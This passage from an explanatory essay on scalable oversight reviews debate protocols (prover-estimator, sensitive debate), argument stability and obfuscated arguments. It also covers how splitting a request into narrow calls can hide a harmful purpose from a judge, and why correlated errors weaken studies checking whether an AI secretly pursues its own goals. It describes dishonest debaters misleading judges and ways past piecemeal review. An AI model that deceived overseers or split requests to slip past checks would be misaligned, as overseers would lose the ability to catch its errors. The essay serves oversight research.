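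The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then cannot point to a probability that is clearly wrong, so it earns almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with the prover, on average over many questions, using comparable computing power. The current version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original main theorem. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten, so the theorem is informative only for splits with few parts.

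The protocol also works only if an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any part. If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies show a drug to be effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

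An AND node is the opposite case. One false subgoal makes the whole split fail, so a split with q subgoals has ρ = q. A long mathematical proof is therefore about as unstable as an argument can be. The protocol treats honest arguments of this kind like obfuscated ones and makes the prover lose with both. This is safe but leaves some true claims without a usable defence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater can either win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue.

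Suppose the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be misreported, so if the second debater picks one of the listed papers at random, the chance of finding a false subclaim is at least one in four. If the argument goes three levels deep, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch the lie more than 99% of the time, even though the complete tree would have nearly a million leaves.

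If the claim is instead that 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority, so the second debater would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this much checking if it can only collect a person's judgements and has no information about how the person reaches them. Their guarantee is otherwise stronger than the earlier one because it holds for each question, not just on average.

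This is good evidence that obfuscation needn't defeat every debate, but it comes from mathematics rather than experiments on language models. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, lists as an open problem whether debates between real models behave as the theory predicts. It is also unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

### Sound parts, wrong whole

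A split can also hide what the parts are for. One call might list which residents of a street are on holiday, and another might explain how a common type of lock works. Together the answers could help a burglar, but a judge who sees only one of the requests has no reason to object. Giving each call a narrow context keeps out misleading cues, but it also hides the purpose of the request.

The closest evidence concerns misleading arguments rather than harmful plans. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct statements that together implied something false, leaving the honest debater no single statement to dispute. They fixed this by adding a question to each round about which answer the statements support, so that the debaters could dispute the inference itself. The equivalent for a tree would be to have someone judge each subgoal and also judge every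 AND node with the parent goal in view.

Judging the whole from its parts is harder when the parts are uncertain and share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false in a way that makes them all wrong, that chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could approve every study and still accept a combined estimate that is far too confident.

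Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method of splitting up oversight handles such shared errors well. Selecting a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but the overseer would then have to trust whoever selected them. They suggest that diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other might help. A shared assumption resembles a shared subgoal in an AND/OR graph, except that the graph records which subgoals are shared, whereas the assumption may appear nowhere in the tree.

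### What an overseer gains

A tree could help an overseer in four ways, and the evidence for each is different:

| Possible gain | What researchers have measured | What they have only argued |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what the system tried | Nothing about its value to a reader, although systems such as Maestro keep one | The record helps people find mistakes |
| Places to intervene | Planted mistakes change the final answer more often than in a chain of thought | A person who corrects a step gets a better answer |
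| Limits on each call's context | One model from 2023 was less affected by a user's wrong suggestion | Current models benefit as much |
| Checkable claims | Lean can check every step, and people judging film reviews beat chance under favourable cut-offs | People can reliably check large trees about open-ended questions |

Being able to intervene at individual steps may be less useful than it looks. In Anthropic's study, even with separate calls, the model kept its answer after about two-thirds of the planted mistakes. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered, but a person's correction to a step could also leave the answer unchanged.

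Limiting context can deprive both the model and the overseer of useful information. It kept a misleading suggestion away from the subquestions, but it also kept Ought's judges from seeing the surrounding text that would have exposed some false claims. One compromise would be to give the model calls narrow contexts and let the overseer open the whole tree, though the overseer would then have too much to read again.

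Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to measure these benefits more directly. Researchers would choose tasks that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, then test how much an oversight method improves the non-specialists' judgements. To test a search tree, they could show one group only the finished answer and another group both the answer and the tree, and give both groups the same amount of time to find the errors a specialist had identified.
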